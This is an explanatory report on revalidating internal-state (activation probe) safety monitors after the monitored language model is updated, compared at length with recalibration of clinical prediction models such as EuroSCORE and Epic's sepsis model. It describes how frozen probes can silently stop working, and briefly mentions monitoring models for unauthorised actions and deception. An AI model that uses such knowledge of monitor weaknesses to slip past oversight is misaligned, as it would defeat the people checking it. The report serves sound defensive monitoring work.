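# Revalidating internal-state safety monitors when the monitored model is updated or replaced

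## What is an internal-state monitor, and what counts as an update?

An internal-state monitor is a classifier that turns the numbers a language model computes while processing text into a score for some property, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack or whether the model has just made up a citation. Many safety monitors use only text, but an internal-state monitor is fitted to the internal numbers of one particular model, called the monitored model. Developers revise their models often, sometimes within weeks, and a revision can change those numbers. The monitor may then keep producing scores that no longer mean what they used to, without any error message.

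### Activations and layers

A language model's tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model holds a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width and is usually in the thousands. The list passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an adjustment from the token's current list and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's list. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. An activation here means the list for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

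Training, rather than a designer, determines what each of the d coordinates means, and a second training run from a different starting point would give them different meanings. One could even shuffle the coordinates of a finished model and adjust its weights to match. The model would still produce exactly the same text, but a classifier trained on the old order would produce meaningless results.

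### Building a probe

The usual monitor is a probe, a small and often linear classifier built from labelled texts. For a bioweapons filter, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*) used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get weapons information and half harmless. Hallucinations need finer labels because one long answer can mix real and invented details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*) had a model write long factual answers, then had a second model with web search mark each name, date or citation as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and the labelling pipeline caught 729 of the 904 errors the team planted in Wikipedia passages. Labelling errors make any accuracy figure for the probe less reliable,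 including figures from later re-tests that use the same labels.

Next the team runs the texts through the monitored model and records activations at a chosen layer. The choice of layer varies considerably. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used a layer from the middle of the model, while Obeso and colleagues used one about 95% of the way up. Each token yields its own activation, so the designer also needs a rule for combining them. Averaging is simplest, but a short harmful passage in a long prompt barely changes the average. One remedy in the bioweapons work was to score every token, keep a running average of the scores that favours recent tokens, and take its highest value.

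Many designers then standardise the activations, so that coordinates with large values do not dominate the fit. For each coordinate j they compute the mean m_j and standard deviation v_j over the training texts, and replace h_j by

z_j(x) = (h_j(x) − m_j) / v_j.

The probe's score is a weighted sum of these plus a constant:

s(x) = w·z(x) + b.

The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score s into a number between 0 and 1 that can be treated as a probability. An optimiser adjusts the weights w and the constant b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows steeply as the probe assigns a higher probability to the wrong label. The monitor flags text x when s(x) ≥ T, where T is a threshold.

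The finished monitor therefore consists of a layer number, a combining rule, the stored means and standard deviations, w, b and T. An update to the monitored model can invalidate any of these separately. A probe is frozen if its owner changes none of them after the update, and refit if the owner trains it again from scratch on the updated model's activations. Refitting needs labels, but not always new ones. Obeso and colleagues found that labelled answers from one model could train effective hallucination probes for others.

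### Measuring how well it works

Suppose a probe scores nine texts that played no part in its training. Four are harmful and score 3.1, 2.2, 0.9 and −0.6. Five are benign and score 1.4, 0.3, −0.2, −1.1 and −2.0. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful texts that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign texts that it flags. Both depend on T:

| Threshold T | Harmful texts flagged | True-positive rate | Benign texts flagged | False-positive rate |
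|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| −1.0 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Each row is a possible operating point, the pair of rates at the threshold in use. AUROC is the area under the curve that joins these points, and it summarises how well the monitor ranks harmful texts above benign ones. It equals the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random benign one. The harmful text scores higher in 16 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs here, so AUROC is 0.80, whereas random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Because the calculation doesn't use T, a monitor can keep its AUROC through an update while its alarm rate becomes far too high or too low.

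Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what an operator needs. The operator chooses a tolerable false-positive rate, finds the threshold that gives it, and measures recall there. In the toy example, recall at a 20% false-positive rate is 75%. Real deployments need a far lower rate because nearly all traffic is benign. If 100 of a million daily conversations are harmful, a 1% false-positive rate produces about 10,000 false alarms against at most 100 real ones. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports 78% recall at a 1% false-positive rate for Claude Fable 5. Its method has the model write an assessment of its own conversation, so it is not an activation monitor, but the statistic works the same way. A positive was any conversation that a stronger classifier flagged, so the 78% measures agreement with that classifier.

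AUROC is a poor guide to performance at low false-positive rates, since most of the curve covers rates too high to tolerate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also found recall at a single low false-positive rate too noisy for comparing classifiers, so they averaged recall over rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to the lower rates.

### Two things called calibration

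In statistics, a classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are positive. Engineers who build monitors often use "calibrate" to mean choosing an operating point, by setting the threshold to give a target rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way when it describes classifiers calibrated to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

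Calibration and the choice of threshold are separate matters. Multiplying every score and the threshold T by ten leaves the monitor's decisions unchanged, but it pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1, so they no longer match observed frequencies. Even if a probe is perfectly calibrated, its owner still has to decide how many false alarms to accept. Anthropic describes that decision as the size of a "safety margin" around harmful requests. A wider margin blocks more innocent requests and lets fewer harmful ones through, and the company set it wider for Fable 5 than for its previous models.

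### What monitors look for, and where they run

Researchers have built probes for several properties. The hallucination probes of Obeso and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, against 0.71 for a more compute-intensive method that samples several answers and measures how far their meanings diverge. Earlier work by Marks and Tegmark, which Obeso and colleagues cite, trained linear probes to find directions in activation space related to truth. Deception is a harder target because a false statement may be an honest mistake. Labels for deception therefore have to account for what the model itself represents as true, which an outsider cannot simply look up.

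Harmful requests are the easiest of these to label, and the deployments that developers have described most fully target misuse. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed misuse probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. They also tested a two-threshold arrangement in which the probe decides cases with very low or very high scores and a language model judges the rest. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

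Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ runs a linear probe on all traffic. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45. In December 2025 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic alongside normal service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%. The team did its design experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, but the production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses that model's activations, which suggests that the team refit the probe. If the probe scores a harmful exchange too low, the exchange may never reach the second classifier, and even if it does, the faulty score still counts toward the final score.

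Both Anthropic and OpenAI extended the approach during 2026. SC Media reported that Claude Fable 5 launched in June with the same two-stage design for cyber misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again describes a probe that screens all traffic and a trained language model whose verdict is combined with the probe's to decide whether to block. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI added activation classifiers to two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and these can intervene while the model is still answering. The classifiers pause a suspect response and send it for a separate check, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the safeguards for the next model, Astra, as building on those for GPT-5.6. Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions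 by the model itself, however, checks the model's reasoning and actions. The evidence from production therefore concerns misuse, while the evidence on deception and hallucination probes comes from experiments.

### Kinds of update

In this report, an update is any change to the monitored model's weights or arithmetic that alters the activations it computes for a given text. The mildest updates change only numerical precision. Running the same weights in a shorter number format, or on hardware that adds in a different order, changes the rounding. Quantization goes further by storing each weight in fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4 instead of 16. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values within its block, so nearly every weight changes slightly and the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

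A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction beside them. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, with B tall and thin and A short and wide. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers against 16.8 million in W, or 0.8%. Some monitors include their own adapter. Obeso and colleagues raised their probe's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.90 by training adapters along with it, but had to add a penalty to limit changes in the model's behaviour. If such an adapter runs inside the live model, it counts as an update for every other probe on that model.

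Full post-training starts from the existing weights and changes all of them, through further training on example answers or through reinforcement learning. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The ordinary objective doesn't require the student's internal coordinates to resemble the teacher's, even when the two models have the same shape. A new release of the same size may come from a new training run and so share no starting point with its predecessor. Larger models and new architectures change the shape.

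| Update | Same width, layers and tokenizer? | Can the old probe be run? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision, quantization | Yes | Yes |
| LoRA adapter | Yes | Yes |
| Full post-training | Yes, apart from any added tokens | Yes |
| Distillation | Only if the student copies the teacher's shape | Sometimes |
| New release, same size | Often, but not necessarily | If width and layer count match |
| Larger model | No, usually wider and deeper | Not without a mapping between the models |
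| New architecture | Seldom | Rarely, and the old layer number may have no counterpart |

The order is rough, since harsh quantization may well disturb activations more than a light adapter does. "Can be run" means only that the new activation has d entries and the old layer number still exists. If the new model is wider, so that a probe with 4,096 weights meets an activation with 8,192 entries, the software stops with an error. If the update keeps the shape, the probe returns an ordinary-looking score whether or not that score is right. A new tokenizer is even harder to notice, because an average over the last 16 tokens still runs without an error even though 16 tokens now cover a different stretch of text.

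Some changes that look like updates do not change the model. The products Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and different safeguards, so the same text produces the same activations in both. But their users may send very different requests, and that alone can worsen a monitor's performance. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, even though the model had not changed.

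Product names also don't reliably show how much a model has changed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), ten weeks after 5.1, but an outsider can't tell from the version number whether the developer retrained the model from scratch or only adjusted the previous weights. In August OpenAI shipped a revised GPT-5.6 Sol under the existing name, with the same set of safeguards as in July. OpenAI had already warned in the July system card that it continually updates its models, so its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those it published at launch.

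## How does medicine revalidate prediction models, and how far does the comparison hold?

Doctors have used clinical prediction models for decades. These are equations or algorithms that turn facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, into the probability of an outcome, such as death after surgery. They often perform worse in a new hospital or after some years of use, and medical statisticians have developed a routine for measuring and correcting the decline. Much of this routine also applies to linear probes, which have the same mathematical form as many clinical models. The main difference is that updating a language model can change what the probe's inputs mean, while the meaning of a clinical input such as age rarely changes.

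EuroSCORE, a European score for the risk of dying after heart surgery, is a typical case. The EuroSCORE developers give its logistic version as

p = e^LP / (1 + e^LP), with LP = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + …

Each x is 1 if the patient has a given risk factor and 0 if not, except for age, where x is 1 for patients under 60 and rises by 1 per year after that. Each β is a weight. LP, the linear predictor, corresponds to the probe's score s. Solving for LP gives LP = logit(p), where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p).

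### Testing an unchanged model on new patients

Developers usually start with internal validation, in which they refit the model on repeated samples of their own patients and test each version. This exposes overfitting, but all the patients still come from the same source. External validation uses patients who played no part in development. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, stress that it involves no refitting. The team applies the developers' equation unchanged and compares its predictions with what happened. The equivalent for a monitor is to test the frozen probe.

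The new patients may come from later years, other places, or another kind of care, as when a team tests a specialist hospital's model in general practice. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 papers offering such guidance. It found that methodologists consider a test on later patients a weak form of external validation and a test in another kind of care the strongest.

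The established minimum is to measure both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the medical term for the ranking ability that AUROC measures, and medical authors often call AUROC itself the C-statistic. Calibration here has its statistical sense and does not mean setting a threshold. To measure it, statisticians fit a very small regression to the new patients, with the old model's LP as the only input:

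logit(p) = a + b·LP

Here p is the actual risk. If the old model is still right, a is 0 and b is 1. Written in odds, the equation becomes

actual odds = e^a × (predicted odds)^b,

so a multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor and b stretches or squeezes the predictions.

Calibration-in-the-large is the value of a when b is held at 1. A positive value means the outcome is more common than the model predicts, and a negative value means it is less common. If a is −0.69, every patient's true odds are half the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 50% is really 33% and a predicted 5% is 2.6%. The O/E ratio is a cruder measure of the same error. It is the number of observed events divided by the number expected from the model's predictions.

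The calibration slope is b. When it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, as is typical of overfitted models. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, a predicted risk of 95% corresponds to an actual risk of 81%, and a predicted 5% to an actual 19%. A slope above 1 means the predictions are not extreme enough. At b = 0 the score has no linear relation to the log-odds of the outcome, and a negative b means higher scores go with lower risk.

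Suppose an old model assigns a 10% risk of death to each of 800 new patients and a 50% risk to each of another 200. The expected number of deaths is 80 + 100 = 180. If 80 of the first group and 50 of the second die, the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) is 130/180 = 0.72.

| | Risk in the group of 800 | Risk in the group of 200 | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's prediction | 10% | 50% | 180 |
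| What happened | 10% | 25% | 130 |
| Prediction with a = −0.46, b = 1 | 6.6% | 38.7% | 130 |
| Prediction with a = −1.10, b = 0.5 | 10% | 25% | 130 |

With b held at 1, the best-fitting a is −0.46. Adding this to every LP corrects the total, but only because the errors in the two groups now cancel, and the predictions for the 800 patients are worse than before. Fitting a and b together gives −1.10 and 0.5, which corrects the predictions in both groups. Because the two values of a differ, anyone who reports a should say whether b was held at 1 or fitted too. Neither correction changes the patients' ranking, so AUROC stays at 0.61.

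Real validations show the same need for several measures. Riley and colleagues fitted a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack to 2,188 patients in one region of a large trial, then tested it on the trial's other 38,642 patients. The AUROC of 0.81 and O/E ratio of 1.01 were both reassuring, but the slope was only 0.72 because the model overstated risks above about 20%. A common calibration plot, which divides patients into ten equal-sized groups, would have hidden most of the error because nine groups lay below 20%. The error probably mattered little in practice, because a doctor is unlikely to treat "high" and "very high" risk differently. Their second model, for the return of breast cancer within five years, had a good slope of 1.10 but an O/E ratio of 1.27.

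AUROC can also mislead, because it falls when patients are more alike, even if every weight in the model is still correct. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe a test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC dropped from 0.76 in development to 0.64 on external data. About a third of the drop occurred because the external patients were more alike.

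### The ladder of updating

If the old model does not perform well enough, the team can choose among repairs of increasing size. The table shows how many numbers the team must estimate for each repair, using a model with a constant and eight weights as the example.

| Step | What the team changes | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the intercept | Adds a constant to every LP | 1 |
| Adjust the slope as well | Also multiplies every LP by b | 2 |
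| Revise the weights | Re-estimates some or all of the β's | Up to 9 |
| Extend the model | Adds new predictors | 9 or so, plus one for each new predictor |
| Rebuild | Starts again, including the choice of predictors | All of them |

The first two steps are recalibration. They suit a model that still ranks patients well but predicts risks that are too high, too low or too spread out. Revision is needed when particular predictors have gained or lost importance, because multiplying the whole linear predictor by one number can't correct one weight relative to another. Extension adds predictors that the old model lacked, such as a new tumour marker. Bigger repairs need data from more patients, because estimating more parameters raises the risk of fitting noise. Statisticians have devised formal tests for choosing the smallest sufficient repair.

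Binuya and colleagues found a consensus that a team with a reasonable existing model should evaluate and adjust it before building another. Rebuilding discards information from earlier studies, which often had far more patients than the new team has, and a model fitted from scratch to a small dataset may fail at the next hospital. Rebuilding also tends to produce near-duplicates. Around 60 models predict the course of breast cancer, most of them from the same predictors, and more than 300 predict cardiovascular disease. Evaluating the existing model first also shows the team how much adjustment it needs, if any. Several methodologists consider poor discrimination a worse fault than poor calibration, because recalibration can correct poor calibration by changing one or two parameters but can't restore a model's ability to rank patients by risk.

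An updated model is partly new, so the guidance recommends evaluating it again. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, set out five levels of evidence. A newly derived rule is at the lowest level and shouldn't guide care. A rule that predicts well in one setting similar to the original can be used cautiously on similar patients, and success in varied settings justifies confidence in its predictions. The top two levels require evidence that using the rule improves doctors' decisions, in one setting and then in several.

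All this is established advice for regression models, but Binuya and colleagues found no updating methods for deep neural networks. Recalibration, however, needs only a model's output. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) cites a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees, whose predictions of stroke recovery went wrong on outside data. Its users corrected the predictions by fitting logistic regressions to them. The gap in the guidance matters less for a linear probe because the probe is itself a logistic regression, although the network that supplies its inputs is not.

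### EuroSCORE, a decade of heart surgery

EuroSCORE's developers collected data on 97 risk factors for each patient and published the first version, a simple points system, in 1999. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, they built it from 14,781 patients at 128 centres in eight European countries, and the logistic version followed in 2003.

A later study, summarised by Van Calster and colleagues, followed the score through 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died in hospital, against an average prediction of 5.6%. By the end, the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, while the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The O/E ratio fell from about 0.73 to 0.37. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

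The two averages moved apart for two reasons. Patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, so the equation, as designed, gave them higher risks. Anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare also improved, but the equation had no term for that. AUROC alone would not have shown the problem, but the score would have badly misled a surgeon who used it to tell a patient the odds, or a regulator who used it to judge whether a hospital had more deaths than expected.

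An intercept adjustment would have removed much, but not all, of this error. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, let the weights vary over time and found that only some changed much. The extra risk from an urgent operation was fairly stable, whereas poor left ventricular function and surgery on the thoracic aorta carried less risk than the fixed equation assumed. They concluded that heart surgery needs a risk model that is either refitted regularly or updated continuously.

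The developers chose to rebuild the model and released EuroSCORE II in 2012, based on 22,381 patients from 154 hospitals in 43 countries. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, tested it on all 103,404 adult heart and chest operations in a Dutch registry from 2013 to 2019, three months at a time. It ranked patients well, with AUROC between 0.82 and 0.89, and its calibration slope stayed around 1. But it overstated mortality throughout, with calibration-in-the-large between −0.81 and −0.02 and an O/E ratio between 0.50 and 0.95. Dutch hospitals therefore still needed to check the rebuilt model, even though it did not decay as the old one had. A slope near 1 with a negative intercept is the textbook case for the smallest repair on the ladder, which adjusts only the intercept.

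This drift affects different kinds of models. Van Calster and colleagues also describe work by Davis and colleagues, who used US veterans' records from 2003 to build several models of hospital-acquired kidney injury, including logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks. Over the next nine years, AUROC stayed near 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

### The Epic sepsis model

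EuroSCORE became outdated slowly, and it still ranked patients well by risk. The sepsis model from Epic Systems, a company whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, had a different fault. Sepsis is organ damage from the body's response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released its model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression that rescored each patient every few minutes.

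Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 of their hospital's admissions and got 0.63. It raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined the outcome. Epic counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on those labels learns to predict when clinicians suspect sepsis, which the clinicians already know.

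*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a model's score depends on which predictions are counted. The study scored the same unchanged model in three ways on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 counting every prediction up to discharge, 0.62 counting only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, counting only those made before any sign that staff had begun to test or treat for it. Earlier predictions also rest on less data, which may explain part of the fall. Even so, reporting only the 0.87 would have left out that the model was of no use when a doctor needed it. Results elsewhere also varied widely, from 0.47 to 0.83 across the published outside tests cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic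 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic responded in 2022 with a second version, a set of boosted decision trees that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, while the old version kept scoring the same patients in the background. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, and the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Because all four had tuned the new version beforehand, the comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from that of the better algorithm. Only the new version raised live alerts, and staff who respond to an alert may order the cultures and antibiotics that the study counted as evidence of infection. That would make the new version look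 more accurate than it is, although overall sepsis rates did not rise.

For anyone who runs a monitor, the study's most telling result is that the sites needed different thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alarm had to be set at a score of 14 in Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases than it intended, and nothing in the software would have shown this. By August 2025 the new version was running in 731 hospitals, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

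### One external validation, or repeated local ones?

A model usually passes internal validation and then external validation before it goes into use. Cases like these have led some researchers to criticize external validation. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, argue that it is insufficient and perhaps unnecessary, particularly for models whose inputs reflect how a hospital works as well as the patient's biology. Researchers often choose the outside dataset because it is easy to get. A good result on it applies to that hospital in that period, and nobody has a validated way to measure whether another hospital is similar enough for the result to apply there too. They think a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai would need explaining.

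They propose recurring local validation instead. Each hospital would test the model on its own records before switching it on, or run it in silent mode, recording scores without showing them to staff. It would then repeat the test at intervals while the model is in use. Software companies already treat their deployed models this way.

Van Calster and colleagues agree with most of this account of the problem, but they don't think external validation should be dropped. They cite a model of death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) was 0.65, but the range predicted for a new group was 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital that adopted the model couldn't know in advance whether it would overstate deaths fourfold or predict only about half of them. They conclude that no model is ever simply "validated", and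 they call for more external studies in more places, plus a local one before each adoption. Riley and colleagues also write that a model is "never completely validated", but they think each good result in a new setting makes success in the next one more likely. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, object to the word "validation" because it suggests a yes or no answer, when the purpose is to measure how well a model performs.

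Part of the disagreement arises because validation serves different purposes. A health service choosing among 60 breast cancer models needs to know which ones tend to perform well in new places, and only tests in many places can show that. A hospital about to start using one needs to know whether it works there this year. For that purpose, the argument for local testing is much stronger, and Wong and colleagues' four thresholds support it, even though each site had tuned the model. But a small hospital may need years to collect enough cases for local testing, since a common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it.

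An AI lab is unusual in that it both develops the monitor and runs the system where the monitor is used, as if a model's developer also ran the hospital. It can therefore test locally at every update, but those tests lack the independence that medical guidance recommends for external validation. Epic's figures were not wrong by Epic's own definition of sepsis, as one of the Michigan researchers acknowledged, and it took outsiders using a different definition to find the problem.

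### Mapping the comparison onto monitors

No medical guideline covers probes on language models. The correspondence below is a proposal, reasoned out from the shared mathematics.

| Clinical prediction model | Internal-state monitor |
|---|---|
| Patient | Response, or the whole exchange |
| Predictor, such as blood pressure | One coordinate of the activation |
| Linear predictor LP | Probe score s |
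| Outcome, such as death or sepsis | Whether the response was a lie, an invention or help with misuse |
| Hospital or period | Version of the monitored model |
| Risk at which the doctor acts | Threshold T |

Medicine distinguishes prognostic models, which predict a future event, from diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is already present. EuroSCORE is prognostic, while most probes are closer to diagnostic models, because the text is already harmful or harmless when the probe scores it. This makes monitors easier to revalidate in one respect. If a risk score leads doctors to treat high-risk patients successfully, the predicted deaths don't happen and the score looks wrong. But when a misuse monitor blocks a harmful request, a reviewer can still label the request because it is on record.

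The outcome row also fits better than one might expect, because although death is unambiguous, many medical labels are as disputable as "was it a lie?". Van Calster and colleagues describe seven expert radiologists who looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and agreed unanimously on only 52. The Epic case shows what happens when developers and users define such an outcome differently. Still, whether a patient has sepsis does not depend on the hospital, whereas updating a model may change what it represents as true, and therefore whether a false statement it makes is a lie.

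A probe also has thousands of predictors, one for each coordinate, whereas the heart attack model had eight. Revising individual weights is therefore a moderate repair for a clinical model, but for a probe it requires many labelled texts or strong restrictions on the weights.

By far the largest mismatch is in the predictor row. A systolic blood pressure of 150 means much the same in Leiden as in Atlanta, so a weight fitted in one place is a sensible guess in the other. But coordinate 2,017 of an activation has no meaning outside one set of model weights. Suppose a probe has weights 2 and −1, and a text's activation is (3, 1). The score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. If an update swaps the two coordinates and adjusts the rest of the model to match, the same text has activation (1, 3), and the frozen probe gives it 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. Each weight is now applied to the wrong coordinate, as if a medical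 model multiplied its weight for age by the patient's blood pressure. The update lost no information, since a probe with weights −1 and 2 would return 5 again.

Recalibration cannot fix a fault of that kind, because a and b adjust the score only after the probe has combined the wrong numbers. If the score is no longer related to harm, the best-fitting b is close to 0 and every text receives about the same probability. A medical model usually needs new weights because the relationship between risk factors and the disease has changed, whereas a probe can need entirely new weights even when the property it detects has not changed. The risk is greatest after a new training run and smaller after rounding or a light adapter, which may leave the old coordinates largely in place.

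### When the instrument changes

Medical predictors don't always keep the same meaning either. Van Calster and colleagues report a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours in which the share recorded as taking hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20%, depending on the clinician. The clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and some asked more thoroughly than others. New laboratory kits and scanners cause similar inconsistencies. Such a change of equipment is the closest medical parallel to a model update, with the monitored model corresponding to the scanner and the probe to the risk equation that uses the scanner's output.

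Statisticians call the problem predictor measurement heterogeneity. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) studied it with algebra and simulations in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, treating each new way of measuring as the old one plus some form of error. An earlier summary of the work, in the proceedings of the 2018 symposium *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, reports that measurement differences can greatly affect a model's performance in a new setting. According to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Luijken and colleagues also found that changed measurement procedures disrupted calibration in nine examples with real data.

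A simple error model shows which repairs could work. Suppose a new instrument reports x* = c + k·x + noise in place of x. If each predictor has only gained its own constant c, every patient's LP shifts by the same total amount, and adjusting the intercept undoes the shift. If all predictors have also been stretched by a common factor k, a slope of b = 1/k corrects for it. If they have been stretched by different factors, or if each new reading mixes several old ones, the equation needs new weights. Noise is the worst case, because reweighting the same readings can't fully recover the information it destroys. The same algebra applies to activations. A constant shift or an overall stretch, which an update might cause by making all activations larger, would leave a frozen probe's ranking intact but make its threshold wrong. Mixing is rare in the medical case but likely when a model is retrained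 from scratch.

Van Calster and colleagues note that a stricter measurement protocol at a new site can make a prediction model perform worse. One reason is that a regression fitted to noisy readings gives them less weight than it would give precise ones. When the model is then applied to precise readings, its weights are too small and its predictions too close to the average. By the same reasoning, a frozen probe could perform worse on an updated language model even if that model represents harmful intent with less noise than its predecessor.

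Researchers trained a neural network to find hip fractures in 17,587 X-rays, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78. When they compared fracture patients with others of the same age, sex, weight and history, AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on hospital procedures, including the scanner's make and model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. The network had apparently relied largely on clues about who the patient was and how the hospital had handled the case. A probe may likewise have learned a feature that happened to accompany deception in the old model, and an update could remove that feature without removing the deception.

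### Running the same text through both models

Labs can run the same texts through the old and new monitored models and compare the frozen probe's scores. Because the cases are identical, any change in the scores must come from the update. Hospitals can't make this comparison with patients. They couldn't, for example, operate on the same patient in 2001 and again in 2011 to see whether EuroSCORE's error came from sicker patients or better surgery. Labs can detect a change in scores without labels, but they need labels to tell whether the monitor got worse.

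Medicine has partial versions of this. Wong and colleagues ran two sepsis models on the same patients, which compares the models within one hospital but doesn't test either one across hospitals. A laboratory can split a blood sample between an old assay and a new one, which compares two measurements of a single predictor. More often, a hospital has to estimate the effect of a measurement change it cannot yet observe. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, developed a way to do this and illustrated it with differences in how clinics measure body mass index when they predict diabetes. An AI lab doesn't have to estimate the change, because it can record the new model's activations before anyone outside the lab uses the model.

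The medical case against rebuilding is also weaker for probes because a lab can re-run its texts. A hospital can't measure its former patients again on a new scanner, so a rebuilt clinical model starts with only the patients seen since the change. But a lab can feed its whole labelled collection through the updated model in an afternoon and fit a new probe to all of it. Obeso and colleagues found that labelled answers from one model can train good hallucination probes for another, which also supports rebuilding. The advice to test the old monitor first still holds, since the test shows whether the frozen probe is safe to leave running until the new one is ready. The advice to prefer the smallest repair is much weaker when a full rebuild takes little effort and uses all the old data.

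The advantage is greatest for misuse monitors that judge the user's request, because a request for help with a cyberattack keeps its label whichever model receives it. Lies and hallucinations are harder because the label applies to the model's own response, and the updated model will usually write a different one. The lab can feed the old response to the new model word for word, so that both models are compared on the same text. But the new model is then processing a falsehood it didn't write, and its activations may not resemble those it has when it generates one itself. The lab can instead let the new model answer afresh, but then someone has to label the new answers, and the two sets of cases no longer match.

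## How often do monitors stop separating cases after an update?

Published answers range from almost never to about half the time. In one 2026 benchmark, light fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of nearly half the frozen probes by 0.05 or more. In two other studies from the same year, much heavier retraining left AUROC almost unchanged. In all three, the model kept the same dimensions, so the old probe could still run.

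### Quantization and fine-tuning

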